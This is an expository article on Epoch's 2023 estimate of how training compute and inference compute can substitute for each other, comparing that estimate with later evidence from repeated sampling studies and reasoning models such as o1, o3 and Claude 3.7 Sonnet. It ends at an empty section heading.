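# Epoch's 2023 estimate of the tradeoff between training and inference compute, and how it held up after reasoning models

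## July 2023: what the report measured and the numbers it gave

The research organisation Epoch (now Epoch AI) published *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, on 28 July 2023. Training an AI model takes a very large amount of computation once, and running it takes a much smaller amount for each answer. Several techniques let a developer use more computation for one and less for the other while the system performs equally well. Villalobos and Atkinson studied five of these techniques and estimated how much computation each could save in one phase and how much extra it would require in the other.

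### Training compute and inference compute

Compute is an amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total used to train a model. Inference compute is the amount used to run the trained model, either for one answer or for all the answers it gives over its lifetime. The tradeoff figures in the 2023 report refer to inference compute for one answer.

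The amounts of compute are so large that researchers compare them in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. Two OOM is a factor of 100, and 1.5 OOM is a factor of about 32.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes an answer one token at a time, and each token takes one forward pass through the network. For a model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that pass takes about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP). Training takes more compute per token because it also needs a backward pass through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, a ratio that Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses to compare training and inference compute. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

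Villalobos and Atkinson gave figures of 3 × 10²³ FLOP for training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for one forward pass, so training used as much compute as a trillion forward passes. They proposed a rule of thumb that a single inference takes roughly the square root of the number of FLOP used in training. For GPT-3, that square root is about 5.5 × 10¹¹, less than twice their figure for a forward pass.

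The reason lies in scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to many training runs to predict a model's performance from its size, data or training compute. The most relevant one here comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), found that making the best use of training compute means increasing parameters (N) and training tokens (D) roughly in proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. If D is 20N, training compute is 120N², so N grows with the square root of training compute. The compute for a forward pass does too, at about 0.18 times that square root. This fits an example in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs around 10¹¹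 FLOP for inference.

### Curves of constant performance

The tradeoff can be plotted on a chart with training compute on the vertical axis and inference compute on the horizontal axis, both in orders of magnitude (OOM). Each point represents a way of building and running a system. A line through points of equal performance slopes downwards, because a system trained with less compute needs more inference compute to perform equally well. *GATE* (2025), Epoch's later model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses the same picture.

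Such a curve becomes nearly vertical at one end and nearly flat at the other. Near either end, a developer can add much more of one kind of compute and save hardly any of the other. Villalobos and Atkinson cut each curve off where the marginal exchange rate became worse than 6 to 1, that is, where saving another 0.1 OOM on one side would require 0.6 OOM more on the other. They called the part between the cutoffs the "span of efficient exchange". Each technique thus has two figures, the width of its span in training compute and the width in inference compute.

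### Overtraining

The simplest technique is to train a smaller model on more text. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users may prefer a model with fewer parameters that reaches the same quality through extra data. This technique, usually called overtraining, appears in the report's table as "varying scaling policy", with a span of 1.2 orders of magnitude of training compute for 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute.

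Elsewhere, though, Villalobos and Atkinson wrote that a developer could match Chinchilla by spending 2 OOM more on training to save 1 OOM of inference. The two statements look inconsistent. Hoffmann's scaling law reconciles them. It predicts the model's loss L, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

No model's loss can fall below E. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* lists the fitted constants as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. If N shrinks, D has to grow enough to keep the sum of the last two terms, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

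Making a model a fifth smaller than the compute-optimal one takes about 30% more training tokens, but each token takes less compute, so total training compute rises by only 2%. The inference savings are so large relative to this increase that the reverse trade (using a bigger model to save training compute) fails the 6-to-1 test, so the span begins here. It ends where the model is between a sixth and a seventh of the optimal size and trains on about 108 times as many tokens, using 17 times the training compute. The span covers 1.2 OOM of training and 0.7 OOM of inference, which are the table's figures. A developer who uses a full 2 OOM of extra training compute saves about 0.9 OOM of inference, both counted from the optimum. Rounded, these are the figures in the other statement. The last 0.8 OOM of training adds less than 0.1 OOM of inference savings, and a model much smaller than a tenth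 of the optimal size can't reach the same loss with any amount of data.

The numbers agree, but this method is not precise enough to support two significant figures. The results depend a good deal on the cut-off. With a limit of 2 to 1 instead of 6 to 1, the same formula gives a span of only 0.4 OOM of training compute for 0.3 OOM of inference compute. The numbers also rely on applying the formula far from the models that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the formula predicts the loss of large runs from small ones, and its errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

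The technique worked well enough for companies to use it. Meta had already trained its Llama models on far more text than the amount set by Chinchilla's ratio, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

### Pruning

A developer can also train a model that is larger than necessary, delete most of its connections, usually those with the smallest weights, and train it further so that the rest can adjust. The resulting model needs less compute to run if the hardware can skip the deleted connections. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that this method could reduce inference compute by up to about 1 OOM in exchange for about 1 OOM more training compute.

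Experiments in AIhub's *Speeding up transformer training and inference by increasing model size* (2020) showed that large models survive pruning much better than small ones, which is a reason to train a bigger model and then cut it down. A six-layer model lost much of its accuracy when pruned, and for most inference budgets the best choice was a very large, heavily compressed model. In *Creating Sparse GPT-3 Models with Iterative Pruning* (2022), the chip company Cerebras reported removing 83.8% of the weights from a GPT-3-style model with 1.3 billion parameters with no loss of quality. That cut inference compute by a factor of 3, or about 0.5 OOM, which is half of the span in Epoch's table.

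These are small models, so "about 1" is a rough guess for pruning. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, a 2024 conference paper, pointed out that nearly all work on pruning had used datasets several orders of magnitude smaller than those of large models. An ordinary model keeps improving as it trains on a huge dataset, and it was unclear whether a pruned model could match it with the same training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the inference span to widen by 0.08 OOM for each OOM of training compute.

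### Tree search and the game of Hex

The cleanest measurement behind the report comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using AlphaZero, DeepMind's procedure for learning a game purely through self-play.

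An AlphaZero program chooses each move by running a Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS) rather than playing its network's top-rated move. Starting from the current position, the program follows promising moves and replies until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It adds that position to the tree as a new node, uses the network to estimate who is winning there, and updates its evaluations of the moves that led to it. It repeats this until it reaches its node limit, then picks a move based on the whole tree. Each node requires a pass through the network, so changing the number of nodes changes the inference compute.

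Jones trained every network with 64 nodes per move, then had saved versions play with 1 to 512. Jones measured strength in Elo, the chess rating system in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. On the 9×9 board, the combinations of training and playing compute that gave equal strength fell on straight lines on logarithmic scales. Ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much compute during play. That is 1 OOM for about 1.18 OOM, so the exchange rate in OOM was close to one for one.

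The physicist Jared Kaplan had suggested looking for this side result, and it surprised Jones. A 64-node search with a small network takes about 30 million FLOP, while the largest training runs took 10¹⁷, yet multiplying the search compute helped nearly as much as multiplying the training compute. Jones's explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

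For MCTS, Villalobos and Atkinson put the span at 1.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of 40, in both training and inference compute. Jones's slope applied literally would pair 1.6 orders of magnitude of training with about 1.9 of inference, but this difference hardly matters next to the other uncertainties. They added that the span suddenly shrinks towards zero as a model approaches perfect play, which makes sense because more search can't improve a player that already makes no mistakes.

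Jones had about 2,800 saved versions play each other and used an opponent known to play perfectly as a comparison. Few results about language models rest on such clean evidence. But the rules of Hex are exact, a program can explore future positions without risk, and the largest run was about three million times smaller than GPT-3's. The experiment could not show whether the rate carries over to essays or legal advice.

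### Repeated sampling and AlphaCode

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so asking it the same question twice can give different answers. Repeated sampling uses this variation by generating many answers and keeping one. How much it helps depends on how hard it is to recognise a good answer, so Villalobos and Atkinson gave two estimates.

Epoch used AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, as its example of a case where solutions are hard to verify. A contestant sees a problem with a few example tests and submits a program, which the organisers run against hidden tests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, had the system write up to a million programs per problem but submit only ten. It first discarded every program that failed the example tests, about 99% of the total, which could still leave tens of thousands.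 It then ran the remaining programs on further inputs generated by a second model, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted one from each of the largest groups, on the theory that correct programs are more likely than incorrect ones to behave alike.

The solve rate kept rising with more samples, but each further gain took many more of them. Without the grouping step, the largest model, with 41 billion parameters, solved 16.9% of the problems in a validation set with a thousand samples per problem, 23.9% with ten thousand, 28.2% with a hundred thousand and 31.8% with a million. A model with 9 billion parameters tied with it at a thousand samples and fell 1.7 points behind at a million. Li and colleagues found that better models consistently gain more from each tenfold increase in samples. The solve rate also rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so the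 two curves together show how much extra sampling makes up for a given reduction in training. DeepMind ran short of resources and stopped training the largest model early, so the training curve probably flattens too soon at the top.

Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer can cut training compute by one order of magnitude without losing performance by raising inference compute by 1.45 orders of magnitude (about 28 times). If a model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train and 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, the version with less training takes 10²³ FLOP to train and 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer. It saves 9 × 10²³ FLOP in training but uses 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP more per answer, so the extra inference cancels the saving after about 33 million answers.

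If a computer can check every candidate with little compute, as with a formal proof or a program that comes with its own tests, a correct answer counts however rare it is. A model that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 10,000 tries. Without a checker, that success would be hard to identify among thousands of failures. Li and colleagues reported results for both situations, as the share of problems solved with ten submissions and the share solved if every sample could go to the hidden tests. The ten-submission curve bends down slightly at high sample counts.

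For tasks whose answers are easy to check, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that up to 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) more inference compute could replace 3 OOM of training compute. That is a million times the compute per answer in place of a thousand times the training. The exchange rate, 2 OOM of inference for each OOM of training, is worse than for tasks whose answers are hard to check, but the tradeoff extends further. They expected its span to grow by 0.75 OOM on both sides for each additional OOM of training compute. They also thought that few economically important tasks would qualify, since the goal has to be concrete and within a formal system, and named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

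### Chain of thought

The report gives no numbers for the remaining technique, chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. In 2023, the usual way to get this reasoning was to ask for it in the prompt. The inference compute is easy to estimate, since ten times as many tokens take about ten times the compute. But calculating an exchange rate also requires measuring performance at several lengths of reasoning. Villalobos and Atkinson explained that they could not determine a span because users could usually only turn the technique on or off, not vary its intensity.

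This was a fair description of common practice in mid-2023, but it left out the length of reasoning, which OpenAI's o1 would make adjustable fourteen months later.

### The rule of thumb and the limit on combinations

Epoch AI later reprinted the full set of estimates. The multiples in brackets are the same figures written out.

| Technique | Span in training compute | Span in inference compute | Effect of larger scale | Where models stood in 2023 |
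|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 OOM (16×) | 0.7 OOM (5×) | None | Minimal training compute |
| Pruning | About 1 OOM (10×) | About 1 OOM (10×) | Slightly wider span, better returns to training | Minimal training compute |
| Monte Carlo Tree Search | 1.6 OOM (40×) | 1.6 OOM (40×) | Span vanishes near perfect play | Mixed |
| Repeated sampling, expensive verification | 1 OOM (10×) | 1.45 OOM (28×) | None | Minimal inference compute |
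| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 3 OOM (1,000×) | 6 OOM (1,000,000×) | Wider span | Minimal inference compute |
| Chain of thought | No estimate | No estimate | Unknown | Minimal inference compute |

Villalobos and Atkinson concluded from this that, as a rule of thumb, each technique saves about one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference but increases the other by somewhat more than one order of magnitude. The exception is when solutions are easy to verify.

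The last column matters because a developer can't gain any more from a technique it already uses to the full. GPT-3, Chinchilla and Google's PaLM used neither pruning nor overtraining, so they took more compute to run than necessary. They also used no search or chain of thought, so they could be improved by using more compute on each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson placed that generation near the middle of the combined range, with room to move in either direction.

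Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that combining techniques could save 2 to 3 OOM at most, or 6 and more where verification is cheap. Adding up every row would give about 5 OOM even without cheap verification, but they thought more than two techniques would rarely be different enough to combine well. They confirmed that in at least some cases two techniques together save as much as the sum of their separate savings, but they regarded this as a special case. Techniques combine less well when they work by the same mechanism. Overtraining and pruning both reduce the number of parameters, so after one has shrunk a model, the other has little left to remove. Overtraining and tree search share no mechanism and combine well. Tree search and chain of thought seemed to help mainly with tasks that break down into steps, so on other tasks even 2 OOM might be too high.

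Later papers summarize the estimate in slightly different ways. *GATE* assumes that 1 to 2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute can replace about 1 OOM of training compute, within a total range of a few OOM. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), interprets the report the same way. Pistillo and Villalobos write that 2 to 3 OOM of inference can replace about 2 OOM of training, and that in mathematics and coding 5 to 6 OOM can replace 3 to 4, a slightly better trade than the report's 6 for 3. MIRI also compared the estimate with later models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and found them consistent.

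The evidence for the estimate was thin, as a reader could see in 2023. Apart from loss on ordinary text, the measured tradeoffs came from one board game and one kind of programming contest. The meaning of "equal performance" also varied between rows of the table: equal loss for overtraining, equal Elo in Hex, and an equal share of problems solved for AlphaCode. Adding savings from different rows is risky because these measures do not convert neatly into one another, and Li and colleagues had found that a model's loss was a poor guide to how many problems it would solve. Villalobos and Atkinson conceded in a note to their table that they were extrapolating over many orders of magnitude and that the result deserved scepticism, and they declined to give a precise figure for the general case.

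## 2023 and 2024: the forecasts drawn from the report

Villalobos and Atkinson drew conclusions from their estimates about how companies would build and sell AI systems. Four of these are specific enough to compare with later events:

- Companies will tune the models they offer to the public for cheap inference.
- Much more capable versions of those models, using more inference compute per answer, will exist but won't be available at scale.
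- On some tasks, extra inference compute can make a current model match one trained with about 2 OOM more compute.
- Where a computer can check answers cheaply, the gains can be far larger, but few economically important tasks meet this condition.

### Cheap public models and expensive private ones

The best balance between training and inference compute depends on how much people will use the model. Villalobos and Atkinson considered a case in which 300 million people each send one query a day for a year, at 1,000 tokens per query, which takes about 110 trillion forward passes. Training a model of GPT-3's size at Chinchilla's ratio takes 3.5 trillion tokens. Each training token takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so training is equivalent to about 10.5 trillion forward passes. A year of use therefore takes about ten times as much compute as training.

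With that much use, overtraining a smaller model reduces total compute. By Hoffmann's formula, the model that reaches the same quality with the least total compute in this example has a little under a third of the parameters. It takes about twice as much compute to train, but the total for training and a year of inference falls by more than half.

There were already signs that inference used a lot of compute. At Google, it accounted for about 60% of the compute used for machine learning in sample weeks from 2019 to 2021. In July 2023, OpenAI still limited how much even paying ChatGPT customers could use GPT-4. Neither fact shows how OpenAI built GPT-4, and Villalobos and Atkinson acknowledged that they knew less about it than about older models. They thought GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 were probably closer to the low-inference end of the range than GPT-3 was.

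The incentive to reduce inference compute disappears when a model answers few questions. Suppose a company gives 3,000 employees a version that uses 100 times as much compute per answer, and each employee sends queries as often as a member of the public in the example. A year of their queries would take about 1% of the training run's compute. Serving that version to all 300 million people for a year would take as much compute as 1,000 training runs. This is why Villalobos and Atkinson expected the strongest versions to stay inside companies or go to a small number of customers.

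Epoch based the figure of two orders of magnitude on its estimate of how much training compute a combination of techniques could save. Two orders of magnitude is roughly the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4, ignoring improvements in algorithms. With enough inference compute, GPT-4 might therefore perform like a model larger than any that existed at the time, at least on some tasks.

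Easy verification is useful only if failed attempts also do little harm. Villalobos and Atkinson judged that few important tasks meet both conditions, with hacking and chip design as possible exceptions, but they did not measure this. One of their own examples, a program that has to pass automatic tests, seems to count against their view, because programmers write such tests for a good deal of commercial software.

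Policy proposals in 2023 included a moratorium on training runs above a certain size and a licence requirement for training large models, both of which treat training compute as a guide to what a model can do. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that policies to control the development or spread of dangerous capabilities should allow for amplified models, since some actors could use them effectively even if the public could not. A test of the public version can therefore miss a capability that the same model has when it gets more inference compute.

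### The forecast of equal spending

In early 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on around 10 trillion tokens, and a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference. OpenAI's yearly inference therefore took about as much compute as a large training run. Epoch AI argued that the two were similar because, if a lab can cut either training or inference compute by an order of magnitude by raising the other by about the same factor, it minimises the total by using similar amounts of each.

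A lab might use 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ FLOP) for training and 100 zettaFLOP for all the inference its users need. It could instead use ten times as much compute for training and a tenth as much for inference, and users would notice no difference in quality. Each would then use 10 zettaFLOP, and the total would fall from 101 to 20. A second tenfold shift would bring training to 100 and inference to 1, which would raise the total back to 101.

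The general rule comes from minimising that total. Suppose that saving β OOM of training compute takes α OOM more inference compute. If a lab starts with training compute T and inference compute I, it can reach the same performance with any pair 10^(−βt)T and 10^(αt)I, where t measures how far it moves along the curve. The total is

C(t) = 10^(−βt)T + 10^(αt)I

If T and I are already the cheapest pair, this total has its minimum at t = 0, where its slope must be zero:

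ln(10) × (αI − βT) = 0, so αI = βT

Training should then receive a fraction α/(α + β) of the compute and inference β/(α + β). When α and β are equal, training and inference each receive half.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact exchange rate. If each OOM of training compute replaces 2 OOM of inference compute, a lab with 300 zettaFLOP should put 200 into training and 100 into inference. From an even split of 150 each, it could raise training by 0.1 OOM, cut inference by 0.2 OOM and reduce the total to about 283. The same move from 200 and 100 would raise the total to about 315. The spans from 2023 imply similar splits, with training getting 59% of the compute for repeated sampling where answers are hard to check, and 37% for overtraining. One use of compute would exceed the other more than tenfold only if α were less than a tenth of β or more than ten times β, and no technique in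 the 2023 table is close to either.

The exchange has to work only around the lab's current position. The forecast fails if a lab has already pushed every inference-saving technique to its limit and inference still dominates its costs. At the limit of overtraining, for example, where the exchange rate is 6 to 1, the cheapest split has six times as much inference as training. Epoch AI considered exhausting these techniques the most plausible way for the forecast to be wrong, though new ones might extend the range. It gave less weight to three other complications: inference can run into tighter limits on memory bandwidth, compute bought later is cheaper than compute bought up front, and labs can't predict demand perfectly.

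In a later article about models that a company trains once and deploys many times, Epoch AI used the same exchange rate to argue that AI has increasing returns to scale. Running twice as many copies of a model doubles its output, so for a given training compute T, output is proportional to inference compute I. If one order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute also replaces c OOM of inference compute, output is proportional to I·T^c. With c around 1, a company that doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output. Returns can't keep increasing indefinitely, because the exchange works only over a limited range and every product takes some minimum amount of compute.

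### Gains without retraining

The first large addition to the evidence came in December 2023, when Davidson, Denain and colleagues, including Villalobos, published *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques for improving a model after its main training run, such as better prompts, access to tools, and programs that organise its work. To compare the techniques, they defined the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with a technique as a model trained with C′ performs without it, the gain is C′/C. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 and many had a gain above 20, while the additional training typically took less than 1% of the original compute.

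| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute, relative to the same model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on some tests | 1× |
| Chain of thought | About 9 or more on several tests | Up to 10× |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained verifier | Over 26 on a maths test | 200× |
| Tree search by a coding agent (LATS) | Over 10 | About 80× |
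| Raising AlphaCode's samples from a thousand to a million | Over 100 | 1,000× |

These trades are better than the last column suggests, because a larger model also takes more compute to run. With chain of thought, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat the 540-billion version without it on two sets of maths problems. The reasoning made answers up to ten times longer, but each token took about a ninth of the compute, so the smaller model used about as much inference compute per answer as the larger one. It had needed only about a ninth of the training compute. This gives a first number for the row that Villalobos and Atkinson left blank. The number is probably too favourable, because Google had trained the 540-billion version on too little text for its size, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with newer models.

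The same correction applies to AlphaCode. A version with 300 million parameters and a million samples beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand samples, even though the larger model took about 100 times as much compute to train. Each sample from the small model used about a thirtieth as much compute, so its total inference compute was only about 33 times higher. The small model therefore saved 2 OOM of training compute for 1.5 OOM more inference compute, a better rate over a wider range than the 2023 estimate of 1 OOM for 1.45.

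Toolformer differs because it gained capability with almost no extra training or inference compute. A technique like that improves the whole tradeoff curve, whereas the 2023 estimates describe movement along a given curve.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure, because researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does well, and a high gain can mean only that extra training hardly helps on that test. They suspected that techniques used together would gain less than the product of their separate gains, but had too little data to check. In more detailed policy advice than that of 2023, they advised developers to test for dangerous capabilities with the best available enhancements, treat the results as a lower bound and apply protective measures early enough to leave a safety buffer. They also warned that rules for large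 training runs would miss cheap improvements made afterwards.

### Repeated sampling at scale

The 2023 figures for repeated sampling relied heavily on AlphaCode. In July 2024, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested the technique in *Large Language Monkeys* on five tasks: two sets of maths word problems, formal proofs, programming contests and the repair of real software. They generated up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

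Coverage rose steadily on all five. The most striking result came from SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix reported faults in real software projects so that each project's own tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system limited to one attempt solved 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also solved more problems than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price. Software repair is economically important, so this result weakened the expectation that easy verification would matter in only a few niches.

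Brown and colleagues found that a formula often described the relationship between coverage c and the number of samples k:

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

Here a and b are numbers fitted to each model and task. The curves for models of the same family had similar shapes but started at different points on a logarithmic scale. A smaller model therefore needed roughly a fixed multiple of the larger one's samples to reach any given coverage. This supports the idea of a stable exchange rate measured in OOM, at least within a family and on one task. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. The formula fitted the formal proofs poorly, and Pythia models solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 samples.

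The experiments also showed that extra samples help much less without a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, coverage for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. But someone using the model has to submit one answer. Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer, choosing the one that a separate scoring model rated highest, and combining the two methods. The biggest improvement from the extra 9,900 samples was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Without a reliable checker, the benefit ran out at around 100 samples, or 2 OOM, so Villalobos and Atkinson had been right to give separate estimates for tasks whose answers are easy or hard to check.

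Even automatic checks have faults. About 11% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same solution, but excluding those problems changed the findings little. In the programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

### More inference or a larger model

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, August 2024) tested the tradeoff from the 2023 report directly on a language model. It compared PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, with a model about 14 times larger on 500 problems from MATH. The larger model answered each problem once. The smaller model used extra inference compute either to revise its answer repeatedly or to generate many partial solutions and continue those that a second model, trained to judge each step, rated highest.

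To make the comparison fair, Snell and colleagues gave both models the same total of training and inference compute. A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same text, takes M times as much compute for both. The smaller model saves on training and can spend the difference on its answers. Its inference compute can grow by a factor of

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number it trained on. With M at 14 and R at 0.16, the smaller model gets about 258 times its usual inference compute. With R at 0.79 it gets 63 times, and with R at 22 only 16 times, hardly more than the larger model uses anyway.

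The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium problems, or when R was low, while the larger model generally did better on hard problems and under heavy use. On the hardest fifth of the problems, no method of using more inference compute made much progress. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not exchangeable one for one. A single rate such as "1 OOM for somewhat more than 1 OOM" therefore averages over problems where extra inference compute substitutes well for training compute and problems where it achieves almost nothing.

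The best way to use the compute depended on the difficulty of the problem. Easy problems benefited most from revision, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty took as little as a quarter of the compute that ordinary repeated sampling needed for the same accuracy. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) later compared strategies on eight open models and likewise found that no strategy was best in every case.

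Snell and colleagues distinguished their work from that of Villalobos and Atkinson, who had mostly analysed language models in cases where the correct answer is known. Their own method had to select answers without access to the correct ones. Their comparison still gave the smaller model some advantages over the larger one. They sorted problems by difficulty by checking 2,048 trial answers to each against the correct solution, and did not count the compute this took. They also gave extra inference compute only to the smaller model.

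Intensive search sometimes found wrong solutions that the judging model rated highly, and the revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers into incorrect ones when it kept revising. Prompting alone did not make existing models good at revising or checking their work, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S* for each skill. They expected developers to build these skills into future models during training.

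## September 2024 to 2025: reasoning models compared with the estimates

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, the month after Snell and colleagues published their paper. It released an early version, o1-preview, in ChatGPT the same day.

### How o1 learned to use more tokens

Earlier models wrote out long reasoning mainly when a user asked for it. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to good answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one failed.

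The effect was largest in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for top US high-school math students, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems with one answer each and o1 solved 74.4%. Sampling GPT-4o 64 times per problem and submitting its most common answer used 1.8 OOM more inference compute but raised its score only to 13.4%. The same method raised o1's score to 83.3%, and choosing among 1,000 answers with a trained scoring model raised it to 93%.

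OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, while submitting 50 of its programs chosen at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection method, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. This fits Villalobos and Atkinson's distinction between answers that are hard to check and those that are easy to check.

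OpenAI published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used per answer. In both, accuracy rises along a nearly straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. The first version had no numbers on that axis, but a later one did, and Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compared the slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Using 100 times more compute per answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At those rates, matching the effect of 100 times more compute per answer takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

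Developers could make such increases because reinforcement learning started from a very small base. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for this stage of o1's training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the same stage of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with similar scores. That is about a fifth of the compute used to train the underlying model. The share was less than 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which was first trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1.

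### o3 and the limit of 2 to 3 OOM

In December 2024, OpenAI let the nonprofit ARC Prize test a preview of its next reasoning model, o3, on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. GPT-4o had solved only 5% of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which used about 172 times as much compute.

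o3 used about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, so the extra compute in the high-compute setting went to more attempts rather than longer reasoning. This 2.2 OOM of repeated sampling raised the score by 12 percentage points. Most of the improvement over GPT-4o was already present in the low-compute setting, which still used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by Ord, estimated that the expensive setting used about 10,000 times (4 OOM) as much inference compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, and found no sign of a plateau. This is consistent with Villalobos and Atkinson's limit of 2 to 3 OOM for combined techniques, which applied to the training compute saved. At their rate of 1.45 OOM of inference for each OOM of training, saving that much would take 2.9 to 4.4 OOM of inference.

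The 4 OOM range also spans several models. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI's public training set, which must have helped by some unknown amount. As Ord pointed out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost per puzzle. Even o3's lower-compute setting used more than 10 times as much compute as o1's lowest. The widest range measured on a single model is the 2.2 OOM between o3's two settings, which is too narrow to test the limit.

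### Epoch's estimate of the gain

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model. They took models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve f that predicts a benchmark score from training compute. They then paired a reasoning model with the ordinary model that it probably came from. If the reasoning model scores s and the ordinary model took C to train, the compute-equivalent gain is

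G = f⁻¹(s)/C

The numerator is the training compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. The gain of o1 at its high setting over GPT-4o was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on MATH level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME. They also did it for o3, though they were unsure whether OpenAI had built o3 on GPT-4o or on the later GPT-4.1.

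Ho and Berg had too few models or no compute estimates for most other companies. Anthropic was the exception. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer directly or use "extended thinking", a setting with a budget for reasoning tokens. Ho and Berg assumed that this model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, partly because Anthropic described 3.7 Sonnet, when used without extended thinking, as an upgraded version of that model. The gains ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Better training and longer reasoning contributed about equally, so each was worth a factor of about 3.

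A gain of ten is large for something that probably added less than 20% to training compute. Ho and Berg thought it was plausibly larger, on these benchmarks, than the gain from the Transformer, the network design used in modern language models. But they had little data, and some test questions may have leaked into the training sets. The gain also depends on the token budget, and versions of Claude with larger budgets tended to have larger gains.

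Another problem probably makes the estimate too low. Newer models in a family benefit from better training methods as well as more compute, but the fitted curve includes all of the improvement in the effect of compute. This overstates the effect, so the curve reaches the reasoning model's score at too little compute.

### An exchange rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

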